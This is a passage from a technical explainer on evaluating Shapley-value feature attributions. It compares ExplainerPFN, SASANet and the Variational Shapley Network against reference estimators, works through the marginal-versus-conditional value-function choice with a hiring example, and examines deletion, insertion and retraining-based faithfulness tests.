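| TabPFN | 4 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| TabPFN | 6 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| TabPFN | 8 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| TabPFN | 10 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

So ExplainerPFN is about as accurate as TabPFN with five or six examples. The paper claims that high fidelity is possible with as few as two examples, but TabPFN's averages of 0.03 and 0.02 do not support this.

ExplainerPFN's results vary widely between datasets. For the random forests, the correlation was 0.90 on Banknote authentication but only 0.10 on Flags, which has ten features. Accuracy generally fell as the number of features rose, and the average correlation was 0.13 on synthetic tables with 50 features. Fonseca and Stoyanovich consider the scores most trustworthy with up to about eight features. Even within that range, the average correlation over both models was only 0.15 on Abalone and 0.19 on German Credit, which each have seven features.

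### What agreement means without access to the model

Some of ExplainerPFN's error is unavoidable, because different models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose two features are equal in every row of a table. One model outputs the first feature and another outputs the second, so their predictions are identical. For a row where both features are 1, with a baseline of 0, the Shapley values are 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second. ExplainerPFN receives the same table in both cases, so it gives the same answer. If both models are equally likely, its best estimate is 0.5 for each feature, which is wrong for both models.

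The Abalone dataset comes close to this situation. Its features have an average absolute correlation of 0.89 with one another, so it is hard to tell from the predictions which ones the model uses.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge the problem and aim for scores that are "true to the data" rather than "true to the model". Conditional expectation makes this aim precise because it averages only over realistic rows. In the example, if the average prediction is 0, each feature has a conditional Shapley value of 0.5 in both models.

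In principle, one can estimate conditional Shapley values from a large enough table of inputs and predictions, without running the model again. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN to estimate the conditional expectations for any predictive model. This approach often outperformed the best existing methods, especially when the predictive model was smooth.

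However, ExplainerPFN's tests do not measure whether it achieves this aim. The reference values appear to use marginal expectation, so they depend on how the model responds to unrealistic inputs that never occur in the table. A low correlation could mean that ExplainerPFN made a mistake, or that the table contained too little information to identify the model's Shapley values.

A high correlation is also weaker evidence for ExplainerPFN than for an attribution head. ShapPFN's agreement scores measure how well it reports the Shapley values of its own predictions, whereas high scores for ExplainerPFN show that the tested model behaved much as ExplainerPFN's pretraining would suggest. An auditor may be looking for unusual behavior, such as a model relying on sex where most would use income, and good results on ordinary models do not show that ExplainerPFN would detect it.

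Fonseca and Stoyanovich's own case study shows that the scores can be very misleading for an individual. They explained a neural network that uses age, education, income and sex to predict whether people in Alabama have public health insurance. For one person, ExplainerPFN's scores had a correlation of −0.999 with the Shapley values. Sex had a strongly positive Shapley value, but ExplainerPFN gave it a strongly negative score. They recommend using ExplainerPFN mainly for triage and, where possible, checking important findings with methods that can run the model.

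## Why can a head match its own Shapley values and still disagree with KernelSHAP?

SASANet is a network that has an attribution head and can make predictions from any subset of the features. On a census dataset, its attribution scores differ from its own Shapley values by a root-mean-square error of 0.001. KernelSHAP's scores for the same predictions differ from those values by 0.348. Sampling error may account for part of this gap. But KernelSHAP also fills in absent features with other values, while SASANet leaves them out. The two methods therefore estimate the Shapley values of different value functions, and they could disagree even if both estimates were exact.

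### Two correct answers for one prediction

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use the example of a moving company that scores job applicants. The model knows whether an applicant is male and whether they are a good lifter, but it ignores lifting:

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter | 10% | 0 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0% | 0 |
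| Man, not a good lifter | 40% | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 50% | 1 |

Take a man who is a good lifter. His score is 1 and the average is 0.9, so the two features have to share 0.1. How they share it depends on the value function:

| Features present | Marginal expectation | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| male | 1 | 1 |
| good lifter | 0.9 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of being male** | **0.10** | **0.05** |
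| **Shapley value of lifting** | **0** | **0.05** |

Marginal and conditional expectation give different values only for the coalition that contains lifting alone. Marginal expectation draws the applicant's sex from all applicants, so the average score stays at 0.9. Conditional expectation draws it only from good lifters, who are all men, so the average rises to 1.

A head that outputs 0.05 for each feature therefore matches the conditional Shapley values exactly. The same head has an NRMSE of 0.71 and an R² of 0 against marginal reference values. Running KernelSHAP for longer would not improve these figures.

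### True to the model or true to the data?

Merrick and Taly object that the conditional values give credit to lifting, which the model ignores, and hide the fact that the model relies on sex alone. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The other seven also got non-zero conditional scores. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a feature its designers had deliberately excluded. The scores don't break Shapley's rule that irrelevant features get zero, because the rule applies to the value function, and lifting affects the conditional value function even though it doesn't affect the model's output.

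The main argument for conditional expectation is that marginal expectation runs the model on unrealistic inputs. In the example, it uses the model's score for a woman who is a good lifter, and there are no such applicants. A trained network could output anything for her. If it outputs u, the marginal Shapley values are 0.1 − 0.05u for being male and 0.05u for lifting:

| Output for a woman who lifts well (u) | Being male | Lifting |
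|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −10 | 0.60 | −0.50 |

All three networks give every real applicant the same score, and their conditional Shapley values are all 0.05 and 0.05.

Which value function is better depends on what the user wants to know. An auditor looking for sex discrimination needs to know whether the model would reject a strong woman, and conditional values can't show that. Someone who wants to know which traits of real applicants go with high scores doesn't need the model's behaviour on applicants who don't exist, and one strange output for such an applicant can badly distort marginal values for that purpose.

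Marginal Shapley values also depend on the data. Merrick and Taly's second model hires only men who are good lifters, so it treats the two features identically. But for a man who lifts well, these values are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, because 90% of applicants are men and only half are good lifters.

Conditional values also usually have to be estimated, which is a problem in practice. The obvious method averages the predictions for all rows that share the known values, but with continuous features there is often no other such row. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then gets the same score, whatever the model. Averaging over similar rows helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows must be.

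*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* measured this kind of error separately by evaluating every coalition of eight simulated features. Methods that assume roughly normal data did best when the data fit that assumption, but did much worse when it didn't. So a conditional reference can be wrong even when it covers every coalition.

### How SASANet learns its scores

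Sun, Zhu and Xiong (2023), in *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution*, designed SASANet so that nobody has to fill in absent features. The network accepts a set of any size, and its value function is its own output for the features in the set. It has two main parts:

- The sequential module receives the features one at a time in random order. For each, it outputs a marginal contribution that depends on the features before it. Training requires the running total to predict the label at every step, so the total approaches the prediction one would expect from the features seen so far.
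- The attribution module receives the complete input and outputs one score per feature. Training pulls each score towards the contributions that the sequential module gives the feature in different orders, so the score approaches their average. The sum of the scores and a constant is the final prediction.

Predicting the label at every step is essential. Sun and colleagues point out that a network trained only on complete inputs could output zero whenever any feature is missing. Its Shapley values would then be equal for all features and give no information about the data.

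If SASANet learned the moving company's scores as a regression task, its running total would start at 0.9 and rise to 1 after either feature. Whichever feature came first would get 0.1 and the other would get 0, so each would average 0.05 over the two orders, which is its conditional Shapley value.

The proof that the scores are Shapley values requires the running total to be the same whatever order the features are added in. Suppose that when feature *a* is added before feature *b*, each adds 2, for a total of 4, but when *b* is added first, each adds 1, for a total of 2. The attribution module learns the average for each feature, 1.5, and predicts their sum, 3. The output is 2 with *a* alone and 1 with *b* alone, so the Shapley values of this prediction are 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*, which differ from the learned scores.

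Sun and colleagues prove that the order stops mattering once training reaches its optimum, but they note that the sequential predictions can be unstable in practice. On Higgs, a dataset of particle collisions, the sequential module alone had an AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.872 for the full network.

SASANet loses little or no accuracy compared with an ordinary multilayer perceptron. Its AUC was 0.954 on the census dataset (Income), compared with 0.952 for the perceptron. The scores were 0.872 and 0.877 on Higgs, and 0.967 and 0.962 on a dataset of card fraud.

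A journal version, *Toward Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation With Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (2025), presents SASANet as the first self-explaining network with Shapley values for the whole model. SASANet had already computed Shapley values to form predictions in 2023, although Alkhatib and colleagues wrote in their 2025 paper on ViaSHAP that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet done so.

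### What the gap with KernelSHAP measures

To get reference values, Sun and colleagues averaged SASANet's marginal contributions over 10,000 random orders for each of 1,000 test examples. They then repeated the test on shifted data, made by adding a large random offset to each feature. The RMSEs were:

| Dataset | Features | SASANet | KernelSHAP | FastSHAP | SASANet, shifted | KernelSHAP, shifted | FastSHAP, shifted |
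|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 39 | 0.001 | 0.348 | 0.332 | 0.001 | 0.348 | 0.522 |
| Higgs | 28 | 0.005 | 0.402 | – | 0.113 | 0.405 | – |
| Fraud | 30 | 0.033 | 0.514 | 0.473 | 0.082 | 0.494 | 0.550 |

FastSHAP has no results on Higgs because training it took too long.

The paper treats KernelSHAP's entire RMSE as inaccuracy. But the reference values are computed from SASANet's outputs for subsets of features, while KernelSHAP runs the network on filled-in inputs. When features are correlated, these two value functions differ, as in the moving company example.

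SASANet's Shapley values can differ from KernelSHAP's even when the features are independent. For a subset of features, SASANet learns the average probability of the label and converts it to a logit, while KernelSHAP fills in the missing features and averages the logits of the resulting inputs. If two equally likely inputs have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average probability is 0.7, which has a logit of 0.85, but the average of the two logits is 1.10.

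For one Higgs prediction, KernelSHAP scored two related features −6.26 and 6.14, while SASANet's largest score was 0.7. Sun and colleagues attribute this to KernelSHAP's neglect of dependence between features. The moving company example produces the same pattern when the network outputs −10 for an applicant who doesn't exist. The two Higgs scores could therefore be accurate marginal Shapley values that reflect the network's outputs for physically impossible collisions.

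Two further tests would separate sampling error from the effect of the value function. KernelSHAP's regression works with any value function, so researchers could run it on SASANet's own subset outputs, where any remaining gap would be sampling error. They could also run the usual version, which fills in missing features, until it converged. The gap would then come from the value function. The paper reports neither test, nor how many coalitions KernelSHAP used. It also doesn't name the value function used to train FastSHAP, which makes FastSHAP's errors hard to interpret.

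SASANet's low RMSE may measure how well its attribution module learned to copy the contributions from its sequential module. The paper's description suggests that the reference values came from the sequential module's outputs on subsets of features. The attribution scores also match the Shapley values of the final prediction only to the extent that the order of the features doesn't matter.

On shifted data, SASANet's error rose about 23-fold on Higgs and 2.5-fold on Fraud. Its attribution module was trained to match the sequential module on ordinary inputs, and the match gets worse on unfamiliar ones. KernelSHAP does a new calculation for each input, so its error hardly changed. SASANet was still much closer to the reference values than KernelSHAP. Sun and colleagues suggest adding noise to the inputs while training the attribution module, but they don't test this.

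### SASANet's feature-masking test

Sun and colleagues also removed the features with the top scores and measured how much the predictions got worse. The table shows average precision, a measure of accuracy that suits rare outcomes such as fraud, after they removed five features. A larger drop means that the top-scoring features mattered more to the predictions.

| Dataset | No features removed | SASANet's top five | KernelSHAP's top five | FastSHAP's top five |
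|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.686 | 0.361 | 0.518 | 0.613 |
| Higgs | 0.884 | 0.632 | 0.760 | – |
| Fraud | 0.812 | 0.526 | 0.627 | 0.809 |

Starting with no features and adding them gave a similar result. SASANet's top five features gave an average precision of 0.617 on Income, compared with 0.528 for KernelSHAP's. On Fraud, the scores were closer, at 0.812 and 0.802.

The test removes features by leaving them out of the input set, which SASANet learned to handle in training. This avoids unrealistic inputs but favours SASANet, whose scores describe the effect of leaving features out. KernelSHAP's scores describe the effect of replacing features with other values, so KernelSHAP could do worse on this test even if its marginal Shapley values were exact. A more balanced comparison would also remove features by replacing their values.

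### Learned baselines in the Variational Shapley Network

A number such as zero is an ambiguous placeholder for an absent feature when it is also a real value. For example, an income of zero could mean that the income is absent or that the person earns nothing.

To avoid this, *Variational Shapley Network* (Ketenci, Urteaga and colleagues, 2024) converts each feature's value to a vector. When a feature is absent, the network replaces its vector with a baseline learned in training, which need not correspond to any real value. Training also hides features at random, so that the network's outputs for subsets of features approach conditional expectations.

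The team compared this design with an ordinary network that receives baseline values and markers for the absent features. With each network at its best setting, the new design had lower prediction errors on all five simulated datasets. The largest relative improvement was a drop in error from 0.231 to 0.097.

The network outputs a mean and a variance for each feature's score. The variance shows how uncertain the feature's contribution is when the outcome is partly random. A penalty different from ViaSHAP's Shapley loss pulls the mean towards the Shapley value. For a random feature, training draws two coalitions independently, finds the gap between the feature's score and its marginal contribution to each, and multiplies the two gaps instead of squaring one.

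This matters when features interact. In the three-feature example, b adds either 1 or 4 with equal probability, so its Shapley value is 2.5. Even if b's score is exactly 2.5, the gap is always 1.5 above or below, and its square is 2.25. Training could reduce that penalty only by weakening the interaction. The Variational Shapley Network's penalty instead uses the product of two independent gaps, which is 2.25 or −2.25 with equal probability and averages zero. It therefore gives the network no direct incentive to weaken interactions, unlike the Shapley loss in ViaSHAP.

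Ketenci and colleagues compared the learned scores with known Shapley values on a simulated dataset with three features. The scores follow the true values closely in their plots. But the features' effects in this dataset add up, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles interactions.

Reference Shapley values for this network would have to be computed with its learned baseline vectors to match the head's value function. If KernelSHAP only changes the input values, it estimates the Shapley values of a different value function, as it does with SASANet.

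### How noise in the reference lowers agreement

Even with the right value function, sampling error in the reference can make a good head look worse than it is. Let φ be the head's scores, φ\* the exact Shapley values and φ̂ an unbiased estimate of them. On average over repeated estimates,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert^2=\lVert\phi-\phi^*\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi^*\rVert^2$$

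The measured squared error is the sum of the head's own squared error and the reference's. If the head's error is 10% of the length of the Shapley vector and the reference's error is 30%, the measured error is about 32%, and even a perfect head would appear to be off by 30%.

Such noise probably caused much of the initial disagreement that Alkhatib and colleagues found between ViaSHAP's scores and KernelSHAP's estimates, because the disagreement shrank as KernelSHAP used more samples. More samples reduce noise but don't correct a mismatch between value functions. The smaller disagreement doesn't show that ViaSHAP's scores are exact. The best estimate of the true agreement is the level at which similarity stops rising as samples are added.

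Researchers can also correct for the noise with two independent unbiased estimates. They subtract each estimate from the head's scores and take the dot product of the two differences. The noise cancels on average, which leaves the head's own squared error. The Variational Shapley Network's penalty uses the same idea.

Marginal expectation adds more noise because it usually averages over a small sample of background rows. Suppose KernelSHAP uses ten random applicants as background rows in the moving company example. There is a 35% chance that all ten are men. Every coalition then has a value of 1, so both features get a score of zero no matter how many coalitions KernelSHAP evaluates.

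With 150 background rows, the number Sena and Azevedo used for ShapPFN's reference values, the standard error of the score for being male would be 0.024, about a quarter of its true value of 0.10. Merrick and Taly recommend confidence intervals for this reason. They calculate a separate set of Shapley values for each background row, average them, and use the spread to estimate the uncertainty.

### Faster estimators from 2026

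Many estimators reduce noise by evaluating each coalition together with its complement, the features it leaves out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. They split the value function into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, so a feature's contribution to it in one order of arrival cancels its contribution in the reverse order. The Shapley values therefore depend only on the odd part.

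In the three-feature example, no additive scores can match all the coalition outputs, because b and c interact. But additive scores can exactly match the difference in output between each coalition and its complement. The output is 2 with a alone and 4 with b and c, so the Shapley value of a minus those of b and c must be −2. The three values must add up to 6, so a gets 2. The same calculation gives 2.5 for b and 1.5 for c. Pairing each coalition with its complement makes KernelSHAP exact whenever features interact only in pairs.

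OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues built on this result, also handles larger interactions. It fits decision trees to the sampled outputs to find the most important interactions in the odd part, and then includes them in the regression. The team compared it with ten other estimators on eight problems, using roughly 100 model evaluations per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank. The table gives the mean squared errors of three other estimators as multiples of OddSHAP's:

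| Problem | Features | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 13 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Cancer | 30 | 26 | 7.6 | 71 |
| NHANES | 79 | 60 | 11 | 4.1 |
| Crime | 101 | 21 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

LeverageSHAP is an improved version of KernelSHAP, and the RegressionMSR method supplied most of the reference values for OperatorSHAP. OddSHAP had the lowest error of all the estimators on the four problems with 60 or more features, where exact values are infeasible to compute for most models.

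*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of evaluations further. Most estimators fix how they sample coalitions before evaluating any of them. ShapleyOG fits a model to the outputs so far and uses it to choose the next pair of coalitions, the one that should reveal most about the Shapley values. Across 14 problems, it had the lowest overall error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations.

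But choosing the coalitions takes time. When one evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. When it takes 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time.

ShapleyOG is therefore a poor fit for small networks like ViaSHAP's, which processed 1,000 census records in 0.0026 seconds. With 8,192 evaluations, ShapleyOG's own calculations take about 15 minutes for the larger problems. ViaSHAP's network could evaluate more than 300 million coalitions in that time at the speed measured on the census records. ShapleyOG is more useful for checking slow models, such as large tabular foundation models.

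## What do deletion and insertion tests measure?

Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore features in order of their scores and record how the model's output changes. They use the scores only to rank the features. The head's scores of 2, 4 and 0 did as well earlier as the exact Shapley values of 2, 2.5 and 1.5 because both rank the features in the same order.

### The tests step by step

Both tests come from research on image classifiers. According to Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Samek and colleagues introduced deletion in 2015 and Petsiuk and colleagues introduced insertion in 2018. A deletion test for one prediction goes as follows:

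1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest. Some versions rank by magnitude instead.
2. Replace the top feature with an uninformative value, such as zero, and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, record the output again, and continue down the ranking.
4. Average the recorded outputs to get the area under the curve.

$$\text{Deletion}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}f(x\text{ without its top }k\text{ features})$$

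In the deletion test, a low value is good because it means the output fell quickly. The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the features in the same order, so a high value is good.

In the example, both sets of scores rank the features b, a, c. Removing the features in that order lowers the output from 6 to 2, 0 and 0, which average 0.67. Restoring them in the same order raises it from 0 to 1, 3 and 6, which average 3.33.

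Several variants change what the test records:

- The area over the perturbation curve averages the drops from the original output. In the example it is 6 − 0.67 = 5.33, so for a single input it contains the same information as the deletion score.
- Log-odds versions record the logarithm of p/(1 − p) instead of the probability p. If the example's output is a logit, the first two removals lower the log-odds by 4 and then 2, but they lower the probability by only 0.12 and then 0.38. The probability version therefore makes the second removal look more important.
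- Keeping only the top features gives one point on the insertion curve. The output is 1 with only the top feature and 3 with the top two.
- The minimal subset is the smallest number of top features whose removal changes the predicted class.
- Correlation tests compare scores with measured effects. Sensitivity-n removes random sets of n features and calculates the Pearson correlation between their total scores and the drops in output. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) removes one segment of a signal at a time and uses the Spearman correlation.
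- Infidelity is the average squared gap between the drop in output and the total score of the removed features.

| Measure | Head (2, 4, 0) | Shapley values (2, 2.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Insertion | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Area over the curve | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Output with only the top feature | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation, one feature removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spearman correlation, one feature removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
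| Infidelity, all partial removals | 3 | 1.5 |

The first four measures depend only on the order of the features, so scores of 100, 101 and −195, which also add up to 6, would get the same results. The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, but it can't distinguish the head's scores from the Shapley values because the two are perfectly correlated.

Only infidelity distinguishes the two here. Its values equal the Shapley losses calculated earlier, because removing some features is the same operation as keeping the others. So if the test samples its removals from the Shapley kernel, the exact Shapley values have the lowest infidelity of any scores with the correct total. Infidelity tests usually choose removals differently, and the version that Gevaert and colleagues use also rescales the scores first, so doubling every score doesn't change the result.

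### Should exact Shapley values win?

If the features do not interact, ranking them by exact Shapley value gives the best possible order. Removing a feature then lowers the output by its Shapley value, regardless of which other features are absent, so removing those with the largest values first makes the output drop fastest. This assumes that the test and the Shapley values use the same replacement for removed features.

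Interactions remove that guarantee. In the example, the six possible orders give these results:

| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1.33 | 3.67 |
| a, c, b | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| b, a, c (Shapley order) | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| b, c, a | 1.33 | 3.67 |
| c, a, b | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| c, b, a | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Average | 1.33 | 3.33 |

The Shapley order is the best for deletion, but for insertion it only matches what a random ranking would score on average. A head that outputs 3, 2 and 1 would beat the exact Shapley values on insertion, even though all three of its scores are wrong.

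Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, trace this problem to the way Shapley values average contributions over coalitions of every size. In the example, a, b and c contribute 2, 1 and 0 when added first, and 2, 4 and 3 when added last. Ranking the features by either set of contributions gives an insertion score of 3.67. Ranking them by Shapley value gives a lower score.

Kwon and Zou found a similar result for a linear model with 100 correlated features. They used conditional expectation, under which correlated features interact even in a linear model. They added up the gaps between the original prediction and the prediction from the top features, so a lower total is better. The total was 1.65 for Shapley values, 1.49 for the contributions of features added last, and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP, which tries several ways of weighting the coalition sizes and keeps the one that does best on this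 measure. But WeightedSHAP's scores need not add up to the prediction.

Sometimes no single ranking is best at every step. In the example, the best single feature to keep is a, which gives an output of 2. The best pair is b and c, which gives 4 and leaves a out. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that optimising the insertion curve finds the best set of every size if each best set contains the smaller best sets. They acknowledge that this condition is unrealistic for many models.

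Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a separate explainer directly on the test. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps the k features with the highest scores, and adjusts the explainer to raise the probability of the originally predicted class. Across four image classifiers, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, compared with 0.343 for Grad-SHAP, a gradient-based method related to Shapley values. But Møller and colleagues note that Ra-NEM's scores only rank the features and don't give the size of their effects. Ra-NEM therefore could not replace a head whose scores should equal Shapley values, even though it had the best result in this comparison.

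Two features can both have Shapley values of zero even though removing either one changes the output. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) uses the function (x₁ − x₂)² to show how effects can cancel in Integrated Gradients. At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, the exact Shapley values are also both zero, because each feature raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. Removing either feature changes the output from 0 to 1. A correlation test would score the Shapley values lower for this mismatch, although they are correct.

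### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that removing features creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on. If the model's confidence drops when a third of a photograph's pixels are painted grey, the reason could be that the important pixels are gone or that the model handles grey patches badly.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how unusual these altered images are to an image classifier, using the distance between the model's internal representation of each one and that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images much closer to it. This is because insertion starts with a blank image and deletion starts with a real one. For most replacements, the model also confidently predicted a class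 for the blank image, so insertion did not start from a neutral point.

The choice of replacement also affects which attribution method scores best. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods using 11 replacements, including zero, the mean, random noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings changed greatly with the replacement, while the insertion rankings were much more stable. They attribute this stability to the unusual starting images, which favour whichever method most quickly makes the input resemble the model's training data. If so, the stable rankings are weak evidence that insertion identifies the best explanation.

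Even for linear models, the best order in which to perturb features provably depends on how they are perturbed. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so methods that multiply the two, including Integrated Gradients, give the best order. Adding random noise to a feature changes the output by an amount that depends only on its weight, so methods that use the gradient alone give the best order.

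The same thing can happen to an attribution head. Suppose the test on the three-feature model replaces b with 1 instead of 0. Removing b then has no effect, and the deletion score for the order b, a, c rises from 0.67 to 3.67, while the order c, a, b gets 1.67. A head with exact Shapley values for a baseline of 0 would score worse than one that ranks b last. A fair test should use the value function that the head learned, as well as any others that matter to the user.

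### Retraining after removal

One way to make the altered inputs familiar is to retrain the model on them. Cai and colleagues describe the standard method, remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on the remaining features and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the explanation found features important for the task.

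This takes a lot of computation because it requires explanations for the whole training set and a new training run for every explanation method and every share of features removed. The new model can also learn to use features that the original model ignored. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because it measures how informative features are in the data, not which ones the original model uses. They add that the shape of the removed region can reveal the answer.

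ROAR has also produced the surprising result that many popular explanation methods do no better than random removal. Cai and colleagues reproduced this result on three image datasets and traced it partly to negative scores. Suppose pointed ears are strong evidence for "cat" and weaker evidence for "dog". In photographs of cats, the ears get a high score and ROAR removes them. In photographs of dogs, they may get a negative score because they make "cat" more likely, so they stay. Pointed ears then appear only in photographs of dogs, and the retrained model can use them to recognise dogs. Its accuracy stays high, which makes the explanation look bad even if every score was right.

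Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top features and removing the rest, or ranking features by magnitude. To save time, they also fine-tune the existing model instead of training a new one. The fastest version adjusts only the final classification layer, using 10% of the training data and 10% of the usual number of passes. It is about 100 times faster than keeping the top features and retraining fully. Because it leaves the hidden layers unchanged, the result also better reflects the original model.

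Integrated Gradients came first on all three small datasets under the new tests. Cai and colleagues expected this from the method's theory and treat it as support for the tests. That argument is somewhat circular, because such tests are meant to show whether a theoretically attractive method actually works better.

### More realistic replacements

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and fills the gaps with realistic content. For example, a generative model could replace part of a photograph with something that fits the surroundings. This avoids strange inputs, but it can put back the information that the test was meant to remove.

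Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. A correct explanation gives the snow the highest score, so the deletion test removes it first. The generative model then fills the gap with more snow, so the prediction hardly changes and the correct explanation fails the test. The same problem occurs in tabular data when features are correlated. If a model uses income and the test replaces it with a realistic value predicted from job title and education, the model's output may change little.

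Picard and colleagues found that existing replacements involve a trade-off between removing information and keeping images similar to those the model was trained on. Their own replacement is a synthetic image optimised to bring the activations in the model's second-to-last layer to zero. It achieved a better balance than the other replacements, but each model needs its own image, and the optimisation may not find the best one.

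Cai and colleagues add that a new replacement may differ from the baseline used for the explanation, so a poor result may come from that mismatch rather than from an error in the scores.

### Models trained on masked inputs

A third option is to train the model from the start to handle missing features. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa, a language model that already has a special symbol for hidden words. During fine-tuning, they left half of each batch unchanged and, in the other half, hid a random share of the words in each text, from none to all.

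This training did not reduce average performance on complete texts across 16 text-classification datasets. In a statistical test, masked texts were familiar to the model after it, with few exceptions, but were often unfamiliar after ordinary fine-tuning. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that all inputs are familiar.

Madsen and colleagues then hid the words that each of nine explanation methods scored as most important. They recalculated the scores after each round, because hiding one word can make another more important, and measured how much faster accuracy fell than with random masking. On film reviews, the area between the two accuracy curves was 52% for a method that hides one word at a time, 56% for one that searches for the most damaging order in which to hide words, and 32% for Integrated Gradients. Methods based on masking generally did best, which Madsen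 and colleagues expected because the model was trained to handle masks.

Masked training takes less computation than repeated retraining, but it took roughly twice as many passes over the data and was sometimes unstable on synthetic tasks. It also can't be used to test a finished model without changing the model. It is hard to tell whether masked training makes explanations more faithful, because the same test would be unreliable on a model trained without masking.

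The approach may favour attribution heads trained with a Shapley loss, although Madsen and colleagues did not test any. ViaSHAP's network receives masked inputs throughout training, so its outputs on them should be less erratic than an ordinary network's. If the gradient passes through those outputs, the Shapley loss also brings them closer to the sums of the head's scores. Removing a feature then lowers the output by roughly that feature's score, which improves the head's result on the test.

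This would give ViaSHAP an advantage over an ordinary network explained by KernelSHAP, even if KernelSHAP's scores were perfect for that network. SASANet had a similar advantage in its masking test, which removed features in the way SASANet had learned to handle. A fairer comparison would apply both explanations to the same network and repeat the test with a replacement that was not used in the network's training.

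A model's outputs for masked inputs also may not be meaningful, even if it saw such inputs in training. Madsen and colleagues trained their model to give the correct label for masked texts. But ViaSHAP's Shapley loss only requires the output for a masked input to match a sum of scores, so that output doesn't have to be a good prediction from the remaining features.

### Do the tests rank methods consistently?

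Gevaert and colleagues applied 14 attribution methods to eight image datasets and used a range of tests to score the attributions for 256 images from each. Most pairs of tests correlated weakly, so they probably measure different properties. Most tests also ranked the methods differently from one image to the next, and insertion was among the least consistent. The best method on one dataset was often not the best on another.

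Gevaert and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between deletion scores with different replacements. This suggests that the choice of replacement matters little, which seems to conflict with the results of Picard and colleagues. But Gevaert and colleagues calculated the correlations across images, separately for each attribution method, while Picard and colleagues compared the rankings of the methods. An image with a very high original output tends to have a high deletion score with any replacement, so scores can correlate across images even if the ranking of the methods changes. Gevaert and colleagues also removed at most 15% of the pixels, which kept the images closer to the originals.

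More recent results from Møller and colleagues show that a ranking can survive a change of replacement when the methods are far apart. The table gives insertion minus deletion for ConvNeXt, an image classifier:

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The three methods rank in the same order in all three columns, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zero replacement to 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM was also trained with all three replacements. Because the comparison covers only three methods with large gaps between them, the stable order is weak evidence against the instability that Picard and colleagues found among more than 15 methods.

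Changing the model can affect the results as much as changing the replacement. Ra-NEM came first on three of the four classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE was 0.139 ahead. In the fine-tuning tests by Cai and colleagues, Integrated Gradients ranked first on the small datasets but did no better than random on a large vision transformer. A good result for an attribution head on one network is therefore weak evidence of how the same kind of head would do on another.

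### An audit where fidelity stayed at 0.620

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. The dataset has 83 features but only 253 records, and the audit used 30 of them. To measure fidelity, the team replaced the top k features with their means and calculated

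$$F_k=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x\text{ without its top }k\text{ features})|}{|f(x)|}$$

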